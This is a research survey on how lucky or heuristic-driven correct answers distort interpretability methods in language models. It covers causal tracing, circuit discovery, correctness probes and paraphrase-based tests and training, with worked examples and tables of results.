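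*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses facts from CounterFact, keeping those where the model clearly prefers the right answer to a wrong one. This filter should remove many low-confidence guesses, but not correct answers that come from confident heuristics. One of the paper's examples is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", which a model can complete correctly by copying the first word. The same heuristic would wrongly place Michigan City, Indiana, in Michigan.

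### Circuits found by averaging

Causal tracing tests one state or group of states at a time. Circuit discovery looks for a whole circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that could be the mechanism for a behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers collect examples of a task, together with altered versions that have different answers.
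2. For each example, they score every connection by how much the output would change if they replaced the signal on that connection.
3. They average each connection's scores over all the examples.
4. They keep the highest-scoring connections, usually the smallest set that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance.

Testing every connection separately is slow, so many methods estimate the score in step 2. They multiply the change in each connection's signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal.

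To test the result, researchers replace the signals outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))
```

Here m is typically how strongly the output favours the right answer over a wrong one, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.2 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 0.8. A circuit can score above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

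Researchers select examples less strictly here than in causal tracing. They often include examples that the model gets wrong, but they choose tasks on which it is reasonably accurate, and this measure of faithfulness increases with support for the right answer. Averaging has the same effect as before, because it treats every example as an instance of the same computation.

#### Two mechanisms in one circuit

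To see what averaging does, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. If a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, for example, it should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness on each task:

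| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, so the model appears to use different mechanisms for addition and entity binding. Yet the circuit found on the mixed dataset does both tasks at least as well as the specialised circuits. It combines those circuits rather than implementing a new, more general mechanism. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. A dataset that mixed recalled facts with heuristic answers could likewise produce a combined circuit.

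Such mixtures may also occur within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed when the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, the task that supplied 101 of the pairs. All nine pairs in the task of continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways.

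In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

#### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups before step 3 and finding a circuit for each group. Their version records which connections account for 99% of each example's attribution, compresses these patterns, and clusters similar ones. It doesn't need labels for the task or variant each example came from.

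This clustering separated different tasks completely. Within tasks, it worked best on the seven pairs of variants that hadn't transferred in either direction. For those pairs, between 87% and 100% of examples landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The resulting circuits clearly explained different variants for four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random groups showed a boundary between variants for two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits. The researchers also had to specify the number of clusters within a task, which they knew because they had made the variants.

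The method finds clusters that may reflect separate mechanisms, but someone still has to test whether they do. Rai and colleagues compared variants of tasks, not sound and lucky answers. Sorting correct answers this way might separate recalled facts from answers produced by a heuristic, but a heuristic behind a small share of the examples could easily end up inside a larger cluster.

#### When circuits differ, and when they don't

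Finding two circuits doesn't prove there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were. They found 75 circuits, and those for rare and common words had different connections. But the connections that seemed specific to one group also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search on words of similar frequency also gave different circuits that worked equally well. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained models to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised answer after another, and the tests did separate those two mechanisms.

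Rai and colleagues' data support their decision to test transfer instead of relying on overlap. Pairs that transferred in both directions shared about as many connections as pairs that transferred in only one.

The opposite problem also occurs, because knowledge and a shortcut may use largely the same circuit. After "The woman is nice, isn't", the word "she" follows from the meaning of "woman", but after "The nurse is nice, isn't", it rests on a stereotype and is right by luck if the nurse is a woman. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) identified circuits separately for factual and stereotyped prompts like these in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits overlapped heavily, and each could recover most of the performance on the other kind of prompt. One circuit for stereotyped prompts had a faithfulness of 1.0 on a set of factual ones. The examples were already labelled correctly, so better sorting wouldn't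 have solved the problem.

The units that make up a circuit may be too coarse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs for six tasks. With one common scoring method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. When two scoring methods were applied to the same task, their circuits had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A difference between a circuit for recalled answers and one for lucky answers would therefore mean little unless both came from the same method.

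### Errors as evidence about correct answers

A shortcut produces right and wrong answers by the same process. A model that infers birthplace from surnames will correctly say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, but it may well say the same of Charles Lindbergh, who was born in Detroit. If it does, a proposed circuit that gets both right is more accurate than the model, so it can't be a full account of how the model answers.

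Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Much of their work concerns a well-studied name-identification task. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts like this.

They compared a circuit researchers had worked out by hand with three found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. They set signals outside each circuit to average values. The last column includes only correct answers on which the model's preference was about as strong as on its errors.

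| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on model's correct answers | Agreement on model's errors | Agreement on correct answers with similar margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was wrong, the circuits usually failed to reproduce its error and, because there are only two possible names, gave the right answer instead. An overall agreement score would hide this because the model's errors are rare. The figures imply that the manual circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 98.8% of all prompts while failing to reproduce 85% of its mistakes.

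A shortage of errors in the discovery data does not seem to fully explain why circuits match a model's correct answers better than its errors. On a set of science questions where Gemma-2 got 38% of the discovery examples wrong, a small circuit still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors. In a name-identification test, giving errors half the total weight during discovery raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

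#### Close calls

Another explanation is that errors tend to occur when the model's top two options are nearly tied, so any small disturbance could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin, the gap between the top two options. In name identification, large differences between correct answers and errors remained, as the table shows. On the science questions, matching narrowed several of the differences. For one Llama circuit, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but 46.7% on those with margins similar to the errors, lower than the 54.9% on the errors themselves.

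A correct answer with a narrow margin is more likely to be a guess, so the correct answers that the Llama circuit reproduces worst may include many of the lucky ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't check how the model reached those answers, and a sound computation can also end in a narrow margin. Still, a high average on correct answers may come mostly from the easy cases.

#### Repairing the circuit

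Zhang and colleagues then tried to find what the manual name-identification circuit was missing. They searched for attention heads to restore, each at a particular position in the prompt, and rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors without changing its correct answers. The search selected 63 additions.

On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the repair raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar size and structure raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, so a greater tendency to give the wrong name doesn't alone explain the repaired circuit's improvement.

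Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information, for example about "bone", with what the heads would carry for "snack", the repaired circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that the repair had recovered. The object shouldn't affect who receives it. The object presumably also influences the model on prompts that it gets right, sometimes in favour of the right name, but researchers who studied only correct answers would have little reason to notice.

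The manual circuit describes how the model can do the task, but it can't show whether a particular correct answer came from that ability or from an irrelevant influence that happened to help. This limit remains even if a researcher only meant to explain the ability and reasonably treats the model's mistakes as a separate subject.

Choosing circuits by faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a common faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that did worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. They attribute part of this to the test, which replaces signals outside a circuit and so changes the inputs to the components inside it.

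### What an attribution study can claim from correct answers

A study that selects examples only for correctness can still make a sound causal claim about its sample. If restoring a state raises the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points on average, that effect is real even if some of the answers were lucky. A clearly positive average also means the state matters for at least some of the examples.

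A large average effect across correct answers doesn't show that the state matters for most of them, or that it stores knowledge. A component with a small average effect could still be decisive for a minority of answers. Collecting more correct answers with the same mixture of lucky and non-lucky cases only gives a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous average. A probe trained on correctness labels has a related problem.

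Meng and colleagues also supported their conclusion by showing that they could insert new facts by editing a single MLP layer. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that the layer can store a fact in a form the model uses, but not that the model's original answer came from there. Saynova and colleagues likewise distinguish between where a model stores a fact and where it is best to edit it.

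To claim that a component recalls facts, researchers need evidence of recall that doesn't depend on the answer being right, such as evidence from PRISM's popularity and heuristic filters. They also need to report results separately for each kind of answer. For circuits, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct answers and errors separately, at several circuit sizes, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

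Even if causal-tracing results differ between groups of predictions, they may not show which individual answers were lucky. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to use these results to distinguish their four scenarios. On GPT-2 XL, the classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But of 250 predictions that PRISM had labelled as exact recall, it classified 52 as heuristic. About a fifth of the predictions it classified as exact recall belonged to another scenario.

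## How lucky answers distort probes

A correctness probe is trained on right and wrong answers, so it inherits whatever luck the right answers contain. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They run a model on questions with known answers.
2. For each response, they save the activations at one layer and one token.
3. They label the activations 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. They fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score.
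5. They test the classifier on questions that they left out of training.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that such probes work best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the paper's probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a baseline that used only the model's output scores.

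Step 3 assigns the same label to lucky and known answers, so we can't conclude that the probe detects knowledge of the answer.

### What contamination does to the direction

The simplest linear probe scores activations along the line from the mean of the wrong answers to the mean of the right ones. Let μ_K, μ_L and μ_W be the mean activations for known, lucky and wrong answers, and let g be the lucky share of the right answers. The right answers then have a mean of (1 − g)μ_K + gμ_L, and subtracting μ_W gives

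```
direction = (1 − g)(μ_K − μ_W) + g(μ_L − μ_W)
```

The first term is the direction the researcher wants. The effect of the second term depends on how the model represents lucky answers. If they are guesses represented the same way as wrong answers, μ_L equals μ_W and the term vanishes. The direction gets shorter but still points the same way, so the probe ranks responses as before, although noise matters more in a small dataset. If lucky answers come from a shortcut with its own representation, the second term rotates the direction. If they are represented the same way as known answers, the direction stays the same but the probe can't tell the two apart.

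For a two-dimensional example, suppose that one coordinate measures recall of a stored fact and the other measures use of the name rule from the Lindgren example. Wrong answers have a mean of (0, 0), known answers (2, 0) and name-rule answers (0, 2). If 60% of the right answers come from the name rule, the direction is

```
0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 1.2)
```

This direction is 56° away from the recall axis. With a lucky share of 30%, the direction would be (1.4, 0.6), which is 23° away. Saynova and colleagues' filters flagged 60% of the "known" CounterFact facts, so the higher share is plausible.

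Held-out questions don't expose the rotation if their labels are contaminated in the same way. The table compares the learned probe with one that measures only recall, assuming each group is normally distributed around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates.

| AUROC for | Recall-only probe | Learned probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right against wrong answers, held-out questions | 0.67 | 0.84 |
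| Known against wrong answers | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Known against name-rule answers | 0.92 | 0.35 |

The learned probe does better on the held-out questions because 60% of the right answers there also come from the name rule. But it is worse at telling known answers from wrong ones, and it usually scores name-rule answers above known ones. If the lucky answers had been guesses, training would have produced the recall-only probe, with a held-out score of 0.67. Guesses therefore lower the measured score of a sound probe, whereas training on answers from a shortcut can make the probe itself worse while its score stays high.

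Wrong answers from the name rule can correct the rotation. If a fraction w of the wrong answers come from the rule, the mean for all wrong answers moves to (0, 2w), and the second coordinate of the direction becomes 2(g − w), which is zero when w equals g. In a dataset of people with typical names, w is close to zero, and adding people like Lindbergh raises it. Most published probes use logistic regression, which also accounts for how activations vary within each group, but it fits the same labels and can go wrong in the same way.

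### What correctness probes read

A probe rotated toward a shortcut should do badly on a new dataset where the shortcut no longer works. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes across ten datasets and found that most did better than chance on unfamiliar ones, but rarely better than a baseline that used the model's output scores. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. They may be right, but probes that learned dataset-specific shortcuts would fail in much the same way.

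Some shortcuts look like recall, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often occur together. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from those that had little to do with the subject by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. In Llama-3-8B, a probe distinguished right answers from errors unrelated to the subject with an AUROC of 0.93, but from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probe mostly detected whether the model was using stored information about the subject, whether or not the answer was true. An answer that is right only because of such an association would presumably also look like a known fact to the probe.

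Wrong labels can distort probes in the same way as lucky answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write logical conclusions and first graded them by matching keywords. This marked 15.7% as correct, but two stronger models acting as judges accepted only 5.5%, so most of the "correct" labels were wrong. A probe trained on the keyword labels still reached 0.856 in a transfer test, but ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.870. The probe's score was therefore no evidence that it had found anything beyond what was visible in the answer.

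#### Difficulty and timing

Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe can also score well by detecting difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on logic questions with the answers True, False and Unknown. The probe read a small model's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions it scored 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. On a harder set, Kirin added question features such as length and proof depth to the confidence baseline, which then scored 0.681, against 0.683 for the hidden states. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

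Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so its scores reflected something besides difficulty. Part of that was when each response committed to an answer. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the right response higher in 76% of pairs where the wrong response committed first, and in 52% of the other pairs. A simple classifier of the visible words did about as well as the probe. On grade-school mathematics, the probe scored the right response higher in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

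Comparing responses to the same question doesn't remove luck. A blind guess among three options is right a third of the time, so some of the right responses in these pairs may be guesses. A probe that detects hasty reasoning might separate these guesses from soundly reasoned answers, but we can't tell from the labels whether it does.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained correctness probes on 144,000 responses to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models. The probes scored 0.81 for both models, slightly higher than a classifier that used eleven features of the text, which scored 0.78 and 0.77. Removing the effects of length, difficulty and three other variables lowered the probes' scores to 0.73 and 0.72, so much of the signal remained.

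The grader also marked some right answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "true" and the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, which suggests that such grading errors had little effect on the result, but the correction does not address lucky answers.

Correctness labels are also a poor guide to where a response went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues used repeated continuations to find the step after which a wrong response had almost no chance of recovering. In the smaller model, a probe trained directly on these steps landed within two steps of the right one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always picked the same fraction of the way through the response.

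### Control tasks and causal interventions

A probe has to learn from examples, and it may learn the task by itself without the model having represented anything useful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave them a meaningless control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen label. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. They define

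```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the model being probed, because the network could memorise almost any labels.

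When lucky answers contaminate the labels, a probe can have high selectivity because it detects a shortcut's signature in the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the model encodes the target property, which goes too far in this case. In the two-dimensional example, random labels would give either probe an AUROC of about 0.5, so selectivity would be 0.34 for the rotated probe and 0.17 for the recall-only probe.

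A control can instead test one specific explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control. A researcher who suspects the name rule could likewise shuffle labels among questions where the rule gives the right answer, and separately among those where it doesn't.

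Another check is whether the prompt alone is enough to predict whether the answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. A correctness probe can do well on these by detecting dates. The paper adds obscure questions about the past, which the model often gets wrong, and compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic and length.

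Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in a model's reasoning and ran similar checks on probes for those errors. The probes scored about 0.8 in the middle of the network but were at chance at its input, which suggests that the model computed the signal. Bangera and Gupta point out, however, that a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

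Villuri and colleagues report an extreme case of this. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model always answered "YES". All 600 right answers were lucky, because the model would have said the same about an invalid conclusion. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Since "YES" is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, the probe separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones equally well.

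The information even reached the output. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", so the model never answered "NO", but the gap was usually larger for valid conclusions. Requiring a larger gap for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. The usual one is steering, which pushes the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction isn't just a by-product of the computation. Kirin steered along probe directions, but the answers did not improve. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) steered along a direction that predicted how long a model would reason about a problem. The probe's reading shifted in later layers, but the model reasoned for just as long. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger push might still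 have had an effect.

Successful steering wouldn't rule out a shortcut either. In the example, steering along (0.8, 1.2) strengthens the name rule as well as recall, which could raise accuracy on people with typical names. To rule out the shortcut, the test would have to include people for whom the name rule fails.

### Better labels

The most direct fix is to change what counts as a positive example, for example by sampling several answers to each question and using the success rate as the label. A blind guesser on a four-option question has only a 2.7% chance of being right in at least 8 of 16 attempts. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained probes on such success rates in *What Am I Missing?*. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.157 for their smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest.

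But a shortcut can produce answers as stable as those from knowledge, so this label mainly measures stability. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to identify different patterns in those answers. Across four models, the probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions that produced the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

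Even a probe trained on ordinary correctness labels may respond to stability. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained such a probe on a model's first answers, then asked the model to answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both times. The pattern did not replicate on held-out questions for four other models, so it may not be general.

Success rates also give credit to lucky continuations, as the step labels in Math-Shepherd do. But training on success rates changed what Subhnil and colleagues' probes measured. For the larger model, the correctness probe usually scored wrong responses that had become unrecoverable above wrong responses that could still have succeeded. A probe trained on success rates usually did the reverse. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in scoring.

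Another option is to count an answer as known only if the model also succeeds on altered versions of the question. To compare the three kinds of label, suppose a dataset has 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Of the right answers, 40 are known, 30 are guesses and 30 come from the name rule. The means are as before, and guesses look like wrong answers. Repeated sampling catches all the guesses, while altered inputs catch the guesses and 27 of the name-rule answers. The researcher changes the label of every caught answer to wrong.

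| An answer counts as positive if the model is | Direction | Angle from recall axis | AUROC, known against name-rule answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right once | (0.80, 0.60) | 37° | 0.61 |
| Right in most repeated samples | (1.14, 0.86) | 37° | 0.61 |
| Right on altered inputs too | (1.86, −0.20) | −6° | 0.94 |

Removing the guesses makes the direction longer but doesn't turn it. Altered inputs turn it because most name-rule answers are now negative examples.

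Ishraq and colleagues worked on a competition to predict when a model that solved a mathematics problem would still solve it after the problem was changed. If a model always solved the original, the organisers labelled its answer robust when no type of change lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious when at least one lowered it by 25 points or more. A spurious answer in this sense isn't necessarily lucky. In a small sample of olympiad problems, the most damaging change was usually an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, and a model can fail to notice the contradiction even if it solved the original soundly.

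The labels also seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. In all 20 cases where two of the four smaller models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. A probe trained only to predict how long a model would reason, with no robustness labels, was therefore right on 28 of 34 examples. A rule based on the length of the problem was right on 24.

The same probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on those examples but 0.35 on problems from the MATH dataset, where easier problems were less robust. Most of the MATH labels depended on a different type of rewrite, which easy problems had received more often. Labels from altered inputs can therefore contain their own shortcut unless every problem gets the same kinds of alteration.

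## Paraphrases as a test and as training data

Paraphrasing is the mildest way to alter a question, since it keeps the meaning and the correct answer. A model that has learned where Astrid Lindgren was born should output "Sweden" for both "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "Astrid Lindgren's country of birth is". A model that output "Sweden" by luck for the first prompt may well give a different answer for the second.

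### How much repeated passes prove

Suppose that a fraction c of a model's answers come from competence and are right under every wording. A fraction g are guesses, each right with probability b. The remaining fraction s come from a shortcut that gives the right answer under every wording. If the model answers k wordings of a question correctly, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(competent | k passes) = c / (c + s + g × b^k)
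```

The table uses a 50% prior probability of competence and four-option questions (b = 0.25). In the last column, a fifth of the incompetent cases rely on the shortcut, so s = 0.1 and g = 0.4.

| Wordings answered correctly | Only guessing | Guessing and a shared shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% |

Each extra wording divides the guessing term by four but does not change s. With the shortcut, the probability cannot exceed 0.5/0.6, or 83%, however many paraphrases the model passes. The name rule from the Lindgren example is a shortcut of this kind, because every rewording still contains her name. Paraphrases can expose a shortcut that depends on the wording, such as completing "a product created by" with "Apple", but only if the rewording removes the cue.

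The calculation also assumes that guesses are independent. A model that picks option C whenever it is unsure will repeat a lucky answer under every wording, so a tester should shuffle the options as well.

### What paraphrase tests have found

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 hand-checked prompts for 38 relations, such as where somebody was born or which company makes a product. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, and let them choose only among plausible answers. They measured accuracy on one standard prompt, consistency (how often two prompts for the same fact get the same answer), and the share of facts that the model gets right on every prompt.

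BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right on the standard prompt but only 29.5% right on all the prompts, so it got nearly two fifths of the first group wrong under at least one other wording. For example, it correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but filled in "Madagascar" when the prompt used "is native to".

Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation. Its answers don't change when a prompt is paraphrased, and it gets 23.1% of facts right. Those correct answers are all lucky, but they would all pass a paraphrase test. BERT-large could also be consistently wrong. It named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings.

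Consistency scores are easy to misread because they depend on accuracy. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define P_C as the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. They connect this to the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording. If A is overall accuracy, that share works out as

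```
share due to wording = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A))
```

Wording accounts for 31% of the variation in whether a model is right when the model has 80% accuracy and a P_C of 0.9, even though those figures sound stable. The share is 100% for a blind guesser and zero for a model that either knows a fact under every wording or never gets it right. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems and found that consistency rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning.

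#### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model in two stages to write difficult paraphrases of questions. In the first stage, a paraphrase earned a reward for keeping the question's meaning, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and for differing from the other paraphrases in its group. In the second, it earned a reward only if it also made a question-answering model fail a question that the model had originally answered correctly.

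They then tested eight question-answering models on the paraphrases, again using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. The last column below shows how often a model would fail on at least one of five paraphrases if failures were independent.

| Model, on SimpleQuestions | Fails one rewording | Fails at least one of five | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
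| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed a single rewording about as often as the two Qwen models, but its failures were concentrated on half of the questions. This looks like a mixture of stable and fragile answers, which we would expect if some of its right answers were guesses. Most of the small Qwen model's right answers were fragile. GPT-5, since superseded, did much better, but a quarter of its right answers still became wrong under at least one of five rewordings.

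These rates describe paraphrases selected to cause errors, so ordinary users would see fewer failures. The paraphrase writer also learned to satisfy the same judge that later decided whether its paraphrases kept the original meaning, so it may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. But analyses by Yu, Wu and colleagues suggest that changes of meaning don't explain the failures.

### False alarms

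A competent model can fail a paraphrase test if the paraphrase is bad. When graduate students checked a sample of ParaRel's prompts, they accepted 95.5% as paraphrases, and the researchers then fixed many of the rest. Suppose a tester uses the original question and four rewordings, and one rewording in twenty changes the question enough to make a competent model fail. About 19% of competent answers would then fail at least one rewording. With the mixture from the first table (50% competent, 40% guesses and 10% shortcuts), competent answers would make up 44% of those that pass the original question but fail a rewording.

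Some changes of meaning are subtle. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks which two terms describe weather. A model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question asks for terms and the new version doesn't give any. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) finds lower accuracy on reworded benchmark questions, but also some drift in meaning. It suggests testing models on a fixed set of carefully checked paraphrases.

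A rewording can also keep the meaning but make the question harder. *RIDE* (2025) uses item response theory to rewrite mathematics questions so that they are harder for models, and attributes the resulting failures to a lack of robustness rather than a change in difficulty. These two causes are hard to separate, because if a rewording adds work, such as extracting the numbers from a longer story, a model that solved the original soundly may fail because it can't do the extra work.

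The scoring can also cause false alarms. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid answer matching, which rejects synonyms, and from scoring options by their probability instead of reading the model's answer. They conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed. Math checkers can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. If a new wording leads a model to write 0.5 instead of 1/2, a strict checker may record a failure.

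A failed paraphrase is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, at least until someone has checked the paraphrase and the scoring. PRISM's test for confident predictions allows for an occasional bad prompt because it doesn't require every rewording to agree.

### Paraphrases in training

Developers can also train on paraphrases, so that answers that depend on one wording receive less reward. They can add reworded questions to the data, reward agreement across wordings, or give reward only when the model answers every version correctly.

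#### Adding reworded questions

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests the simplest approach, training on paraphrases, with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and a written instruction. Before any extra training, changing individual words in the instructions lowered its success rate by 14.8 points, and restructuring the sentences lowered it by 48.0. The researchers then trained it on its original demonstrations with 210 phrasings of ten tasks. It then succeeded 83.6% of the time on reworded instructions, about as often as on the originals. A control model trained without the paraphrases did 26.4 points worse on reworded instructions than on the originals.

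A robot that ignored its instructions and guessed the task from the scene would also be unaffected by rewording. To rule this out, the researchers gave the retrained model the wrong instruction. It then completed the original task less than 3% of the time, so it was still using the instruction.

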